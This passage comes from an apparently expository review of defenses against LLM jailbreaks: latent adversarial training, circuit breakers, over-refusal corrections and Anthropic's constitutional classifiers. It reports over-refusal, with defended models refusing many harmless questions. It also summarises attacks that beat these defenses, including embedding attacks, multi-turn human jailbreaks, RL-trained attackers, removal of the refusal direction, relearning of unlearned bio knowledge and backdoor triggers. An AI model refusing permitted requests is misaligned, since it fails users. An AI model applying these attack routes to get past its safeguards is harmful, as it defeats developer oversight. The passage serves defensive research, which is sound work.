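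The bound sets that margin. With a bound of 1, the original toy model would still refuse 73% of the time under attack, so it would learn little. A very large bound pushes the activations into regions that no text could produce. Casper and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping each perturbed activation within the range seen in the current batch. They still found the size of a perturbation hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way, so they tried many values.

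They solve the inner problem with projected gradient descent, which moves δ in steps in the direction that raises the loss and scales it down whenever its length exceeds the bound. If the bound is 5 and a step produces δ = (6, 8), which has length 10, the method scales it down to (3, 4).

The layer also matters, and Casper and colleagues chose it by experiment. In language models, a fairly early layer worked best, such as layer 4 of 32 in Meta's open model Llama 2 7B Chat.

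### Results of the untargeted version

Researchers call this first version untargeted because the search tries to make the model fail at the desired behavior without aiming for any particular failure. Casper and colleagues compared it with ordinary adversarial training and with random perturbations of the same size. They implanted trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, by adding poisoned examples to the model's training data. They then trained the model further on clean data with each method and measured its ordinary performance, its robustness to unfamiliar attacks and whether the trojans survived.

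Latent training's largest gains were on images. The researchers measured the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy as the area under a curve. Latent training improved this area 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack and for trojans triggered by a small patch. The advantage was 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features of an image, and about 1% for both robustness and trojans on a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries.

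The results for text generation were mixed. Casper and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat to forget undesirable text and trojans, using two datasets. Latent training removed trojans better than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset but worse on the other, even though the trojans were the same. Under some settings, all three methods entrenched a trojan. The researchers did not test jailbreaks, and they found latent training less predictable and harder to configure than ordinary adversarial training.

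### Aiming at a harmful answer

A language model can fail to refuse without doing anything harmful. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues therefore aimed the inner search at a specific harmful answer in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, which they released in July 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. Casper was also a senior researcher on the paper.

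The training data consist of triples: a harmful request, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. With P as the probability that the perturbed model gives an answer, the inner search minimizes

attack loss = −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c)),

which makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely. The outer update minimizes the same expression with the two answers swapped:

defense loss = −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r)).

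The hypothetical example below shows why the target matters. To keep it simple, the model has only three possible replies.

| Activations | Refusal | Harmful answer | Nonsense | Untargeted objective, −log P(c) (search raises it) | Targeted attack loss (search lowers it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 90% | 4% | 6% | 0.11 | 5.52 |
| Perturbation A | 5% | 5% | 90% | 3.00 | 3.05 |
| Perturbation B | 10% | 85% | 5% | 2.30 | 0.27 |

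An untargeted search selects A, which only breaks the model, while a targeted search selects B, which has the effect of a jailbreak. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two versions on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The untargeted version reduced general performance less and resisted most attacks about as well or slightly worse, but it was much weaker against prefilling and GCG.

They also perturbed several layers at once and found that this usually worked better than perturbing one. They settled on four layers spread through the network (8, 16, 24 and 30 in the jailbreak experiments), each with its own bound on the perturbation. They perturb only the tokens of the request, because the search for the perturbation and the update to the model use different answers.

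Training on refusals alone could teach a model to refuse everything, so the total loss includes a term for ordinary conversations, always computed without a perturbation. In the Llama 2 experiments, this term rewarded the model for reproducing good sample answers. In the Llama 3 experiments, it penalized the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities and those of the original model. The penalty generally preserved performance better, perhaps because the sample answers were sometimes worse than those the model could already give.

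### Jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues tested six attacks and scored them with the StrongREJECT grader. AutoPrompt, like GCG, uses gradients to search for a string of tokens. Many-shot prompts contain a long series of examples. The table shows percentages for Llama 3 8B Instruct, averaged over three training runs for the two trained models.

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent adversarial training |
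|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, plain request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attack success, PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Attack success, prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Attack success, AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Attack success, GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Attack success, many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |

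Refusal training alone stopped most of the gradient-based attacks, but PAIR succeeded more often than before. Adding adversarial training cut PAIR's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3% and halved the success rate of prefilling, but lowered the MMLU score by about 2.5 points. These gains can't be attributed to latent training alone, because the adversarially trained model was also trained against perturbations of its input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The Llama 3 comparison has no model with embedding training only.

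The Llama 2 comparison includes both embedding training without the latent part and R2D2. The combined method had the best average robustness, but its single-turn MT-Bench score was 0.586, compared with 0.622 for embedding training alone and 0.633 for the original model. It matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, and the combined method needed 9 times as many, a reduction of more than 700-fold. The reduction in processor hours was about 36-fold.

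The attack success rates are less reliable than the differences between models. HarmBench's classifier put PAIR's success rate against the original Llama 3 at 54.0%, about six times StrongREJECT's figure. Sheshadri and colleagues read replies themselves and estimated that in some cases most of the attacks even StrongREJECT counted as successes were false positives. They also jailbroke their Llama 3 model by hand with an ordinary English question, although they found this relatively difficult. The six attacks they tested were existing methods, and none was designed around this defense.

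### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

The second experiment was on backdoors, also called trojans. The researchers used five models from a 2024 competition, each of which gave harmful answers whenever the prompt contained a particular keyword. The keyword is in effect a universal jailbreak built into the model, and a defender who does not know it cannot train on prompts that contain it.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with direct preference optimization (DPO), with and without latent adversarial training. DPO trains a model to prefer one of two answers. The defender knew only roughly what the harmful behavior looked like, and trained on a separate public set of harmful and harmless answers. A scoring model then rated the replies, giving higher scores to safer ones.

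DPO alone did little against the backdoors. With the trigger in the prompt, one model's score rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after DPO and to 2.7 after DPO with latent training. Without the trigger, the two methods scored about the same, at 4.4 and 4.3. DPO with latent training had its weakest result on a model whose score rose from −4.6 to 0.0, compared with −4.3 after DPO alone. In one model, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor. MMLU scores usually fell by less than one point, although one model lost 2.3 points when the researchers also trained it on another team's guesses at the trigger.

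The backdoor results are better evidence of protection against unforeseen attacks than the jailbreak results, because the basic version of the training included no triggers. But the attacker had planted one fixed keyword and could not adapt it after the defense was in place.

### Unlearning and relearning

The last experiment tried to make models forget specific knowledge. In one part, adding latent adversarial training to an existing method for unlearning the Harry Potter books further reduced the model's familiarity with them under four methods of eliciting it, including questions in Spanish. Adding it also reduced MMLU accuracy from 45.6% to 43.9%.

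The other part is closer to a bounded category. Zephyr 7B, an open model, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of potentially dangerous biology, where guessing gives 25%. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly, reduced the score to 37.4%. Adding latent adversarial training reduced it to 26.9%, close to guessing.

The researchers then tried to bring the knowledge back by training each model on the same two examples for up to 20 iterations. In models unlearned with gradient ascent, accuracy on the biology test rose to 63.0% without latent training and 55.4% with it. For RMU, the unlearning method that circuit breakers extend, the figures were 50.3% without latent training and 43.0% with it. Averaged over both methods and a matching test of cybersecurity knowledge, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model without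 latent training and 59.9% with it.

Latent adversarial training therefore makes relearning harder, but fine-tuning on two examples still recovered more than half of what had been removed. Anyone who can fine-tune the weights could do this. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not confirm, their hypothesis that the method removes the circuits behind harmful behavior. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended on the choice of data, layers and perturbation size.

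### Over-refusal and calibration

Sheshadri and colleagues reported almost no extra refusals, but they had GPT-4 write the harmless requests and counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a large increase on a harder test. It used 130 questions from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions that sound harmful, and had a language model count both direct and indirect refusals. The original Llama 3 refused 10.0% of the questions, compared with 37.2% after untargeted latent training and 44.6% after targeted latent training.

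Yi and colleagues traced over-refusal to a shift in the model's activations. Before adversarial training, the activations for harmless questions that sound harmful lie close to those for ordinary harmless questions. Afterwards they lie between those for harmless and harmful questions, so the wider margin also makes the model more likely to refuse harmless questions that sound harmful. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) likewise attributes over-refusal to models' failure to separate harmless questions from harmful ones internally.

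Yi and colleagues' method, LATPC, combines a training step with a correction applied when the model is in use. In training, it replaces the inner search with a calculation. It takes the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, keeps the components that vary least between examples, and subtracts them from the activations on a harmful request. This imitates a jailbreak that makes the request look harmless, and the model learns to refuse anyway. In use, a linear classifier at each layer estimates whether a question only sounds harmful. If so, the method moves the activations just far enough towards the harmless side.

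The correction reduced refusals on OR-Bench substantially but did not bring them back to the original level.

| Model | Refusals, original model | LATPC without correction | LATPC with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0% | 52.3% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5% | 83.1% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.1% | 48.5% | 33.1% |

For Llama 3 with the correction, Yi and colleagues report 26.2% in their main comparison and 36.2% in the experiment that isolates the correction, both well above the original model's 10.0%. The test also favored the method, because the classifiers were trained on other questions from OR-Bench.

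The correction had inconsistent effects on robustness. Against a random-search attack, it raised the success rate on Mistral from 10.7% to 26.4% but cut the rate on Llama 3 from 67.9% to 13.8%, which is surprising for a step meant to reduce refusals. The 13.8% figure came from HarmBench requests. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the same attack succeeded 63.0% of the time against the corrected Llama 3, compared with 76.0% against the original model and 67.0% after targeted latent training.

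### Comparison with circuit breakers

Both methods fine-tune a model with a loss that involves its activations. Representation rerouting specifies what the activations on harmful text should not resemble, without specifying the reply, while latent adversarial training trains the model to give a specified reply, whatever activations produce it.

| | Circuit breakers | Targeted latent adversarial training |
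|---|---|---|
| What training optimizes | Turns activations on harmful text away from their old direction | Makes refusals likely while an optimizer perturbs the activations |
| Harmful data | Harmful answers, some with their requests | Harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal |
| Harmless data | Ordinary conversations, refusals and harmless questions that look harmful | Ordinary conversations |
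| Training cost, 8-billion-parameter model | About 20 minutes on one processor | Nine times the passes of refusal training, under 12 hours on one processor |
| Typical reply to a blocked request | Nonsense | A refusal |
| OR-Bench refusals on Llama 3 (original model: 10.0%) | 13.3% | 44.6% |

Neither method adds computation when the model is in use. The difference in harmless data probably explains part of the gap in the last row, since circuit breakers train on questions like those in OR-Bench. The 13.3% may also be too low, because a circuit-breaker model can reply to a harmless question with nonsense instead of a refusal, and the judge had no category for nonsense.

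Targeted latent training also depends on which harmful answers it aims for. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that using a single fixed answer for each request makes the search find much the same failure every time, typically plain compliance, while real jailbreaks also produce role-play, code and replies in other languages. Their method instead searches, without a target answer, for a set of perturbations at an early layer that shift a later layer's activations strongly, consistently across harmful requests, and in directions as different from one another as possible. It then trains the model to refuse under all of them. They report better robustness on three open models without excessive refusals. By this argument, a developer protecting one bounded category needs a training set that covers the different forms a harmful answer can take as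 well as the forbidden topics.

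## Independent tests of circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers, and Sheshadri and colleagues tested latent adversarial training, mostly with attacks that others had designed for other models. Within weeks, outside researchers began attacking the released models, some using the weights and others only a chat interface.

### Attacks that use the weights

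In the original tests of circuit breakers, the attack on the model's input vectors succeeded 15.7% of the time against Mistral and 9.6% against Llama 3. Schwinn and Geisler, of the Technical University of Munich, thought these figures suspiciously low. In other areas of machine learning, an attacker who can change a continuous input without limit should always succeed, so a low success rate usually means the attack was weak.

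In July 2024 they repeated the test in the original code, with the same grader and a better-configured version of the same attack. The success rate rose to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3. They then collected 20 replies per request during the attack and counted the attack as successful on a request if any of them qualified. By that count the attack, whose settings they had not tuned, succeeded on every request against both models.

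HarmBench's classifier graded the replies. Simko and colleagues later found that it too readily counts replies that turn into nonsense as harmful. Schwinn and Geisler read a sample of 20 replies for both models and found only one that the classifier had wrongly counted as harmful. In a sample of 20 replies it had rejected, they found three that were harmful. So grading errors don't account for the result, although a stricter test of the answers' usefulness might have given a lower figure.

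The same attack also succeeded every time against Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and an early version of Mistral 7B, none of which had circuit breakers. By this measure, circuit breakers gave no protection against someone who can edit the input vectors. Schwinn and Geisler acknowledge that such an attacker is unrealistically strong for a closed model. They see the attack mainly as a threat to open models, and as a sanity check on claims of high robustness.

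Attackers who can use the model's weights but must write the attack as real text have a harder task. GCG, which aims only for an agreeable opening to the reply, did poorly against circuit breakers in the original evaluation. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that aims for a harmful reply instead. This version raised the success rate against Llama 3 with circuit breakers from 2% to 23%. The model often began to stutter late in its replies, so some of these successes may have yielded only part of an answer. The gain is still large enough to confirm that GCG's poor result in the original evaluation was partly due to its choice of target.

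### Human attackers in conversation

Most people who misuse a chat model will type to it and respond to its replies. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) tested both defenses under these conditions. The experienced red teamers worked for the data company Scale AI, and most had tested at least three leading language models before release. They could hold a conversation and choose among three settings for the randomness of the replies, but they could not see the model's internals or output probabilities, or write the opening of its reply.

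The red teamers tried 240 requests from HarmBench. Up to three people attempted each request independently, with at most 30 minutes each. A success counted only if the red teamer, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all classified the reply as harmful. GPT-4o rejected about a tenth of the successes that the reviewers had accepted, so the human success rates are conservative.

Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. All the defended models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. For Cygnet, Gray Swan's strengthened version, they quoted the automated results from the original paper.

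| Defense | Best single automated attack | Six automated attacks combined | Human red teamers | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| Cygnet | 0% (quoted) | 0% (quoted) | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

An outside team ran standard automated attacks against circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, and no single attack succeeded on more than 6% of requests. GCG succeeded on 2.9% of requests against each defense. These rates are close to those the defenses' inventors had reported, so the inventors' low figures were not an artifact of their own setup.

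But in the human tests, those rates were a poor guide to what a determined person could do. More than nine in ten of the successful conversations took more than one turn, while the inventors' jailbreak tests had mostly used a single prompt. People also broke Cygnet more often than plain circuit breakers, although Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training looked almost equally strong under automated attack, but people broke latent adversarial training far more often.

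Part of the gap between the two may come from how each model behaves after it blocks a request. Red teamers reported that once the circuit-breaker model had produced nonsense, the rest of the conversation was useless and they had to start again or return to an earlier point. The model with latent adversarial training was also hard to recover after a refusal. But Cygnet kept replying coherently after its circuit breaker had triggered. The red teamers accessed Cygnet through an API that let the conversation continue, whereas the public chat page would have ended it. The table counts only successes before the first trigger, and including later ones raises Cygnet's figure to 77.5%.

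Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated figures directly. People had several turns and several tries, some of the automated attacks had access to the weights, and human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more. More seriously, they report no human results for the original Llama 3, so this test can't show how much either defense helped against people. One red teamer thought the model with latent adversarial training was only marginally harder to break than the original Llama 3, while another found it harder than most models they had worked with.

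The average times are also easy to misread because they cover only successful attempts. Suppose one person had tried each request and every failure had used the full half hour. An attacker would then have needed about 42 minutes for each request broken on the circuit-breaker model and about 27 on the model with latent adversarial training, which reverses the order in the table. The actual time depends on how many people retried each request, but failures matter to an attacker who needs a particular answer.

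A success on one request does not show that a jailbreak is universal, but there are hints that some techniques can be reused. One red teamer reported using the same technique in many submissions against Cygnet, and another found one that worked reliably on the model with latent adversarial training. Li and colleagues also found that a few broad tactics worked on every defense they tested.

Li and colleagues' last experiment is closer to a test of a bounded category. They applied the unlearning method RMU to Llama 3 and used 43 open-ended questions about biology with potential for misuse. The red teamers had no technical training in biosecurity and found half an hour too short, so the researchers removed the time limit and stopped the experiment after 240 hours, or more than five hours per question on average. The red teamers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the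 six automated attacks combined. Despite the extra time, it was lower than the human success rate against any of the defenses on HarmBench. The two experiments used different questions and grading, so they are only loosely comparable. The researchers suspect that an attacker needs some expertise to recover highly technical knowledge. If so, a defense in a technical field may hold up better against novices than its HarmBench figure suggests, and worse against specialists.

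The red teamers also answered an optional survey about using the models. One wrote that a harmless question about what doctors do could make the circuit-breaker model start producing nonsense as soon as its reply mentioned disease. Another wrote that, as an ordinary user, they would have avoided all of the defended models because they were too cautious. These are anecdotes from people who spent their days attacking the models, but they fit the finding by Yousefpour and colleagues that the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 often fails to answer harmless but suspicious-looking prompts.

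### Gray Swan's public contest

Gray Swan, the company that co-developed circuit breakers, opened a public jailbreaking contest on September 7, 2024. According to *Announcing the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship*, contestants would attack 25 anonymized models through a chat interface. A model would count as broken once someone had made it comply with three requests from a short list. The first person to break a model would earn $1,000, or $2,000 if it was one of the last five unbroken models.

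Gray Swan (2024) later counted 631 participants, about 100,000 attempts and 10,000 submitted jailbreaks, but its summary gives no results for individual models. The best account of how the circuit-breaker models fared is *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits* by Croft, a contestant. She writes that three of the 25 models were Cygnet models and that nobody broke any of them in the first 24 hours, so the organizers extended the contest to a month. By the end she had prompts that worked on almost every other model, but she had never broken a Cygnet.

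This seems hard to reconcile with the 70.4% that Li and colleagues measured on Cygnet about a month earlier. The rules probably explain most of the difference. Contestants had to succeed with a single prompt, while nearly all successful conversations in the earlier test took several turns. Croft also recalls that the contest's automated filter blacked out replies from many of the models before she could claim a full success, so contestants were attacking the filter as well as the models.

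The contest is therefore evidence only that Cygnet resisted single prompts from a large crowd of motivated people for at least a day. That is a better test than a fixed list of old jailbreaks. But the requests covered a narrower range than HarmBench's, mainly drugs, explosives and a dangerous bacterium, along with politically charged articles. The developer ran the contest, and the report of the outcome is one participant's recollection.

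### A trained attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench, compared with averages below 10% in the original tests. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write jailbreaks, with the defended model's replies as feedback. The usual objection to Schwinn and Geisler's attack, that nobody can edit the input vectors of a closed model, does not apply to this one, because the attacking model works by sending text and observing the replies.

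The result still falls short of a universal jailbreak, because the attacker could look for a different prompt for each request. The attacker also ran 32 separate sessions of five attempts per request, or 160 prompts, and a commercial service might notice and suspend an account that behaved this way. Nasr and colleagues did not measure effort, so the figure does not show how much work it takes to get an answer.

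Their explanation of the failure is less convincing than the result. They group circuit breakers with defenses that train on known attacks and then fail to generalize to new ones, but Zou and colleagues trained on harmful requests and answers, without the attacks they used for testing. It seems more likely that the training ties the disruption to activations typical of ordinary harmful text, and the attacker finds prompts that lead to the same content through different activations. Simko and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they changed only the formatting or language of a request and its answer.

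Nasr and colleagues contrast these defenses with adversarial training that searches for new perturbations inside the training loop. They argue that only this kind of training has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for. Latent adversarial training is of this kind, but it was not among the twelve defenses they attacked. The 75.4% success rate of human red teamers remains more relevant evidence of its weakness. Latent adversarial training uses small changes to activations, and a patient attacker can change them much more over a conversation.

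### What latent adversarial training changes inside a model

Earlier research found that whether a chat model refuses depends largely on a single direction in its activations. Anyone with the weights can remove that direction, and the model will then mostly stop refusing. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) asked whether latent adversarial training would spread refusal over more directions and so make it harder to remove.

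They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat. One had only its developer's refusal training, one had further adversarial training on its input embeddings, and one had Casper and colleagues' untargeted latent adversarial training at layer 4. They took the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless requests in each of 100 pairs, and calculated how much of the variation among these differences lay along each main direction. They then removed each model's own refusal direction and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused.

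| Version of Llama 2 7B Chat | Variation along main direction | Variation along second direction | Requests still refused after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding adversarial training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | about 54% | about 20% | 16.9% |

Latent adversarial training concentrated refusal, with about 74% of the variation in two directions, which was the opposite of what Abbas and colleagues had expected. An attacker who computes the refusal direction from the model itself can therefore target refusal more precisely. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the model became more vulnerable to this attack than either of the others. The evidence for a difference from plain refusal training is weak, though, because the 95% confidence intervals (13.7% to 20.1% and 16.9% to 23.9%) overlap.

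The high figure for embedding training, 38.1%, partly reflects a poor estimate of the direction, and an attacker could take a better one from another model. When Abbas and colleagues removed the direction found in the latent-trained model from all three models, each refused less than it did with any other direction removed. With a direction taken from the original model, the latent-trained version held up better than the others, but the advantage was small enough that Abbas and colleagues do not call it definitive.

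Latent training may therefore stop a ready-made attack but not a newly computed one when the attacker has the weights. The test covers only one small model and the untargeted method, so it doesn't show how Sheshadri and colleagues' targeted version would behave. It does cast doubt on the idea that latent training in general removes the mechanisms that produce harmful answers, because the model mostly stopped refusing once one direction was removed.

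Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *MULBERE*, tested how well targeted latent adversarial training works in other languages. They collected jailbreaks in languages with large, medium and small amounts of available text and used them to train Llama 2 7B Chat, alternating latent adversarial training with training on ordinary conversations. Average jailbreak success across the languages was 75% lower than for the original model and 71% lower than for a model with English-only latent adversarial training. Performance on ordinary tasks stayed the same or improved.

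Those two reductions are close, so the English-only model was barely better than the original. For example, if jailbreaks succeeded 40% of the time against the original, a 75% reduction would leave 10%. For 10% to be 71% below the English-only model's rate, that rate would have to be about 34%, so English-only training would have removed only about a seventh of the successes. If Dunca and colleagues mean percentage points, the English-only model was just four points better than the original.

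This is a serious limit on a method meant to protect against unforeseen failures, since switching languages takes an attacker no skill. Adding other languages to the training data fixed the problem. Circuit breakers may work better across languages, since translated requests rarely succeeded against them in the original tests, though those tests used different models and requests.

### Access and the cost of an attack

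The embedding attack and the removal of the refusal direction require access to the model's weights, which is unrealistic for a closed model. This access is normal for open models, however, and researchers have mainly tested both defenses on small open models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies puts open-weight models at about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, though this figure covers current models in general and not these two defenses. Li and colleagues' red teamers had only a chat window, so their attacks didn't depend on access to the weights.

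The other reply is that a breakable defense can still be worth having if it makes attacks take more effort. Both defenses stop the easiest attacks, since someone who copies a published prompt or runs a standard program will usually fail. How much effort they add for a skilled attacker is unknown, because the human test had no undefended baseline and Nasr and colleagues did not measure the effort their attacks took. The successful human attacks took about a quarter of an hour each, which would not do much to deter someone who wants a single answer. That time could matter more to a novice who needs reliable answers to dozens of technical questions, but none of these tests measured that.

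The claim that both methods sharply reduce the success of standard automated attacks with little computation still holds after these tests. The results from the trained attacker and the human conversations contradict Zou and colleagues' stronger claim that circuit breakers work against any attack. None of these studies repeated Sheshadri and colleagues' backdoor experiments. They also did not test Zou and colleagues' most relevant result for a bounded category, the low attack success rate after training on chemical and biological content alone, because the outside teams attacked models trained on harmful content in general.

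## Classifiers trained from a written constitution: design, automated tests and costs

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen a model's conversations without changing the model. Sharma and colleagues described the first generation in January 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues described the second a year later.

Sharma and colleagues wanted a filter that a company could afford to run on all its traffic, that would not delay replies or block many ordinary users, and that could be updated quickly when the threat changed. They doubt that methods such as circuit breakers and latent adversarial training can match a filter's robustness by themselves, though they note that those methods could also use their synthetic data.

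### From written rules to training examples

The constitution lists forbidden and allowed categories in plain English. In the published version for chemical weapons, the forbidden categories cover acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also cover ways to evade controls on buying restricted chemicals.

The allowed categories cover harmless chemistry (such as cooking, batteries and school experiments), harmless material on other subjects (such as gardening advice), and harmful material on other subjects (such as counterfeiting money or writing ransomware). The third group is allowed because the filter is meant to block only chemical weapons content. The model's refusal training handles other harmful requests, and a filter that also blocked ransomware would raise more false alarms.

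A helpful-only model then writes questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Even this model sometimes refuses, so another model removes refusals from the data. Otherwise the filter would be trained on refusals labeled as weapons advice.

The researchers then augmented the data by rewriting each example in ways that should preserve its meaning. They translated and paraphrased examples, varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), inserted the questions into known jailbreak formats, and combined these changes. With five languages, four paraphrases and three formats, one question becomes 60 training examples, all with the same label. The aim is for the filter to learn which content is forbidden, whatever its wording.

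The prototype's training data also included attacks from automated red teaming. The researchers gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it plan a long conversation and then fill in each stage. Many attacks got past the target's refusals without getting an answer to the forbidden question, and training on these made the filter worse. The researchers therefore kept only the attacks that produced answers overlapping enough with a helpful-only answer. They added about as many innocent questions on the same topics, for example whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the two sets made up less than 2% of the training data.

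Sharma and colleagues dropped this step for the later filter, which they put through the main automated tests, because the innocent questions were too close to the forbidden categories and added noise to the labels. They also trained both filters on large pools of ordinary harmless text, which Anthropic collected from contractors and not from its customers.

### The input and output classifiers

The first generation has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the user's prompt inside a template that describes the task, and its prediction for the next word serves as the verdict. It also learns to block prompts that set up a private code, because a filter that checks only the reply could not read one written in that code.

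The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing, because users expect to see a reply as it is generated. Sharma and colleagues added a value head, a small layer that converts the classifier's activations at each token into a score z. The logistic function σ turns z into a probability p that the whole reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply when p passes a threshold. In their tests, next-word prediction was more accurate than a value head for both the input and output classifiers, but they kept the value head for outputs because it made streaming simpler.

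For a reply of T tokens with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimizes

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σ over t from 1 to T of BCE(y, p_t).

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −log p_t if the reply is harmful and −log(1 − p_t) if it is not, so it is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. The next-token loss, weighted by λ, limits overfitting by keeping the classifier working as a language model.

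Two natural choices for p_t are the current token's probability, σ(z_t), and the cumulative maximum, which is the highest probability at any token so far. Suppose the classifier gives 0.05, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.20 for the first four tokens of a harmful reply. At the fourth token, the current-token method gives 0.20 and a loss of 1.61, while the cumulative maximum gives 0.80 and a loss of 0.22. The cumulative maximum matches how the filter works in use, because a reply that the system stops at the third token never reaches the fourth.

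The cumulative maximum makes training unstable, however, because only the highest-scoring token receives a gradient. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one method to the other:

p_t = (1 − ω) × σ(z_t) + ω × max over s ≤ t of σ(z_s),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. In the example, when ω is 0.5, the fourth token's value is 0.50.

Both classifiers started from a pretrained model without refusal or assistant training. Classifiers that started from models with that training did worse. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful finds it harder to learn a narrower rule.

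### Why the list of harmless content matters

A filter trained without examples of harmless chemistry can reach a low training error by flagging anything about chemistry. It scores a question about fertilizer nearly as high as one about nerve agents. To keep false alarms within a fixed limit, the operator has to raise the threshold, and more real attacks fall below it. Rules about harmless content therefore help the filter catch more attacks as well as raise fewer false alarms.

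Sharma and colleagues tested this by removing the synthetic data generated from the harmless rules while keeping the general pool of harmless text. Including the harmless rules improved robustness by over 40%. They then removed the three groups of harmless rules one at a time. Each removal reduced robustness, especially for the output classifier, and no single group accounted for most of the effect on both classifiers.

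The developer can also revise the constitution and retrain the classifiers. In preliminary experiments, the researchers reduced false alarms by finding topics that an earlier filter blocked too often, adding them to the harmless rules and retraining. The retain set serves a similar purpose for circuit breakers, but a developer can extend the harmless rules by writing another line of English.

### Automated tests of the first generation

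For the main automated test, Sharma and colleagues trained both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used them to guard a version of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They generated jailbreak attempts on ten questions about chemical weapons by combining published techniques, techniques from their own red teaming, and transformations such as translation. They also set aside 5,681 attempts that used only techniques and transformations absent from the training augmentation. Some of these were new, and some targeted systems guarded by classifiers.

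On held-out attempts, the success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to less than 5% with the classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2026 summary for a general audience, gives the rate with classifiers as 4.4%. At these rates, successes across all 5,681 attempts would fall from about 4,900 to 250. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions, a result more directly relevant to universal jailbreaks than the average success rate.

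The test probably slightly overstates how well the filter works, because the researchers set its thresholds using a jailbreak dataset that included the held-out attempts. They chose the thresholds that caught the most attempts in that dataset while keeping false alarms under set limits. The attempts were also fixed in advance, so the test did not cover attackers who adapt to the filter.

A filter that judges complete replies might also stop a live reply too late. The researchers checked this on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. For each reply that only the output classifier had blocked, they cut the text at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold and had a language model judge what the user would have seen. It judged the visible part harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts.

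In another test, the researchers measured each classifier's contribution, using a random tenth of the prompts that human red teamers had written for the prototype. The last column shows each success rate divided by that of the helpful-only model.

| System | Attack success rate | Share of the helpful-only rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% | 100% |
| Refusal training | about 14% | 88% |
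| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | 13% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% | 3% |

Refusal training stopped about an eighth of the prompts that would otherwise have worked, and the two classifiers stopped nearly all the rest. The input classifier stopped most of these, partly because the comparison added it before the output classifier. Sharma and colleagues give no figure for the output classifier alone, which might have caught many of the same prompts.

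Sharma and colleagues also studied how classifier size and training data affect robustness at a fixed false-alarm rate. Across five sizes of model from one family, larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks, and larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on held-out ones. More training data helped substantially, and more kinds of augmentation generally helped. Output classifiers did better on held-out attacks than on familiar ones, for which Sharma and colleagues offer two reasons. The attacks were new to the input classifier, but the replies were not necessarily new to the output classifier. More unusual attacks also tended to produce poorer replies that looked more suspicious.

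A developer can therefore buy more robustness with a bigger filter, but then it has to run that filter on every conversation.

### False alarms and overhead in the first generation

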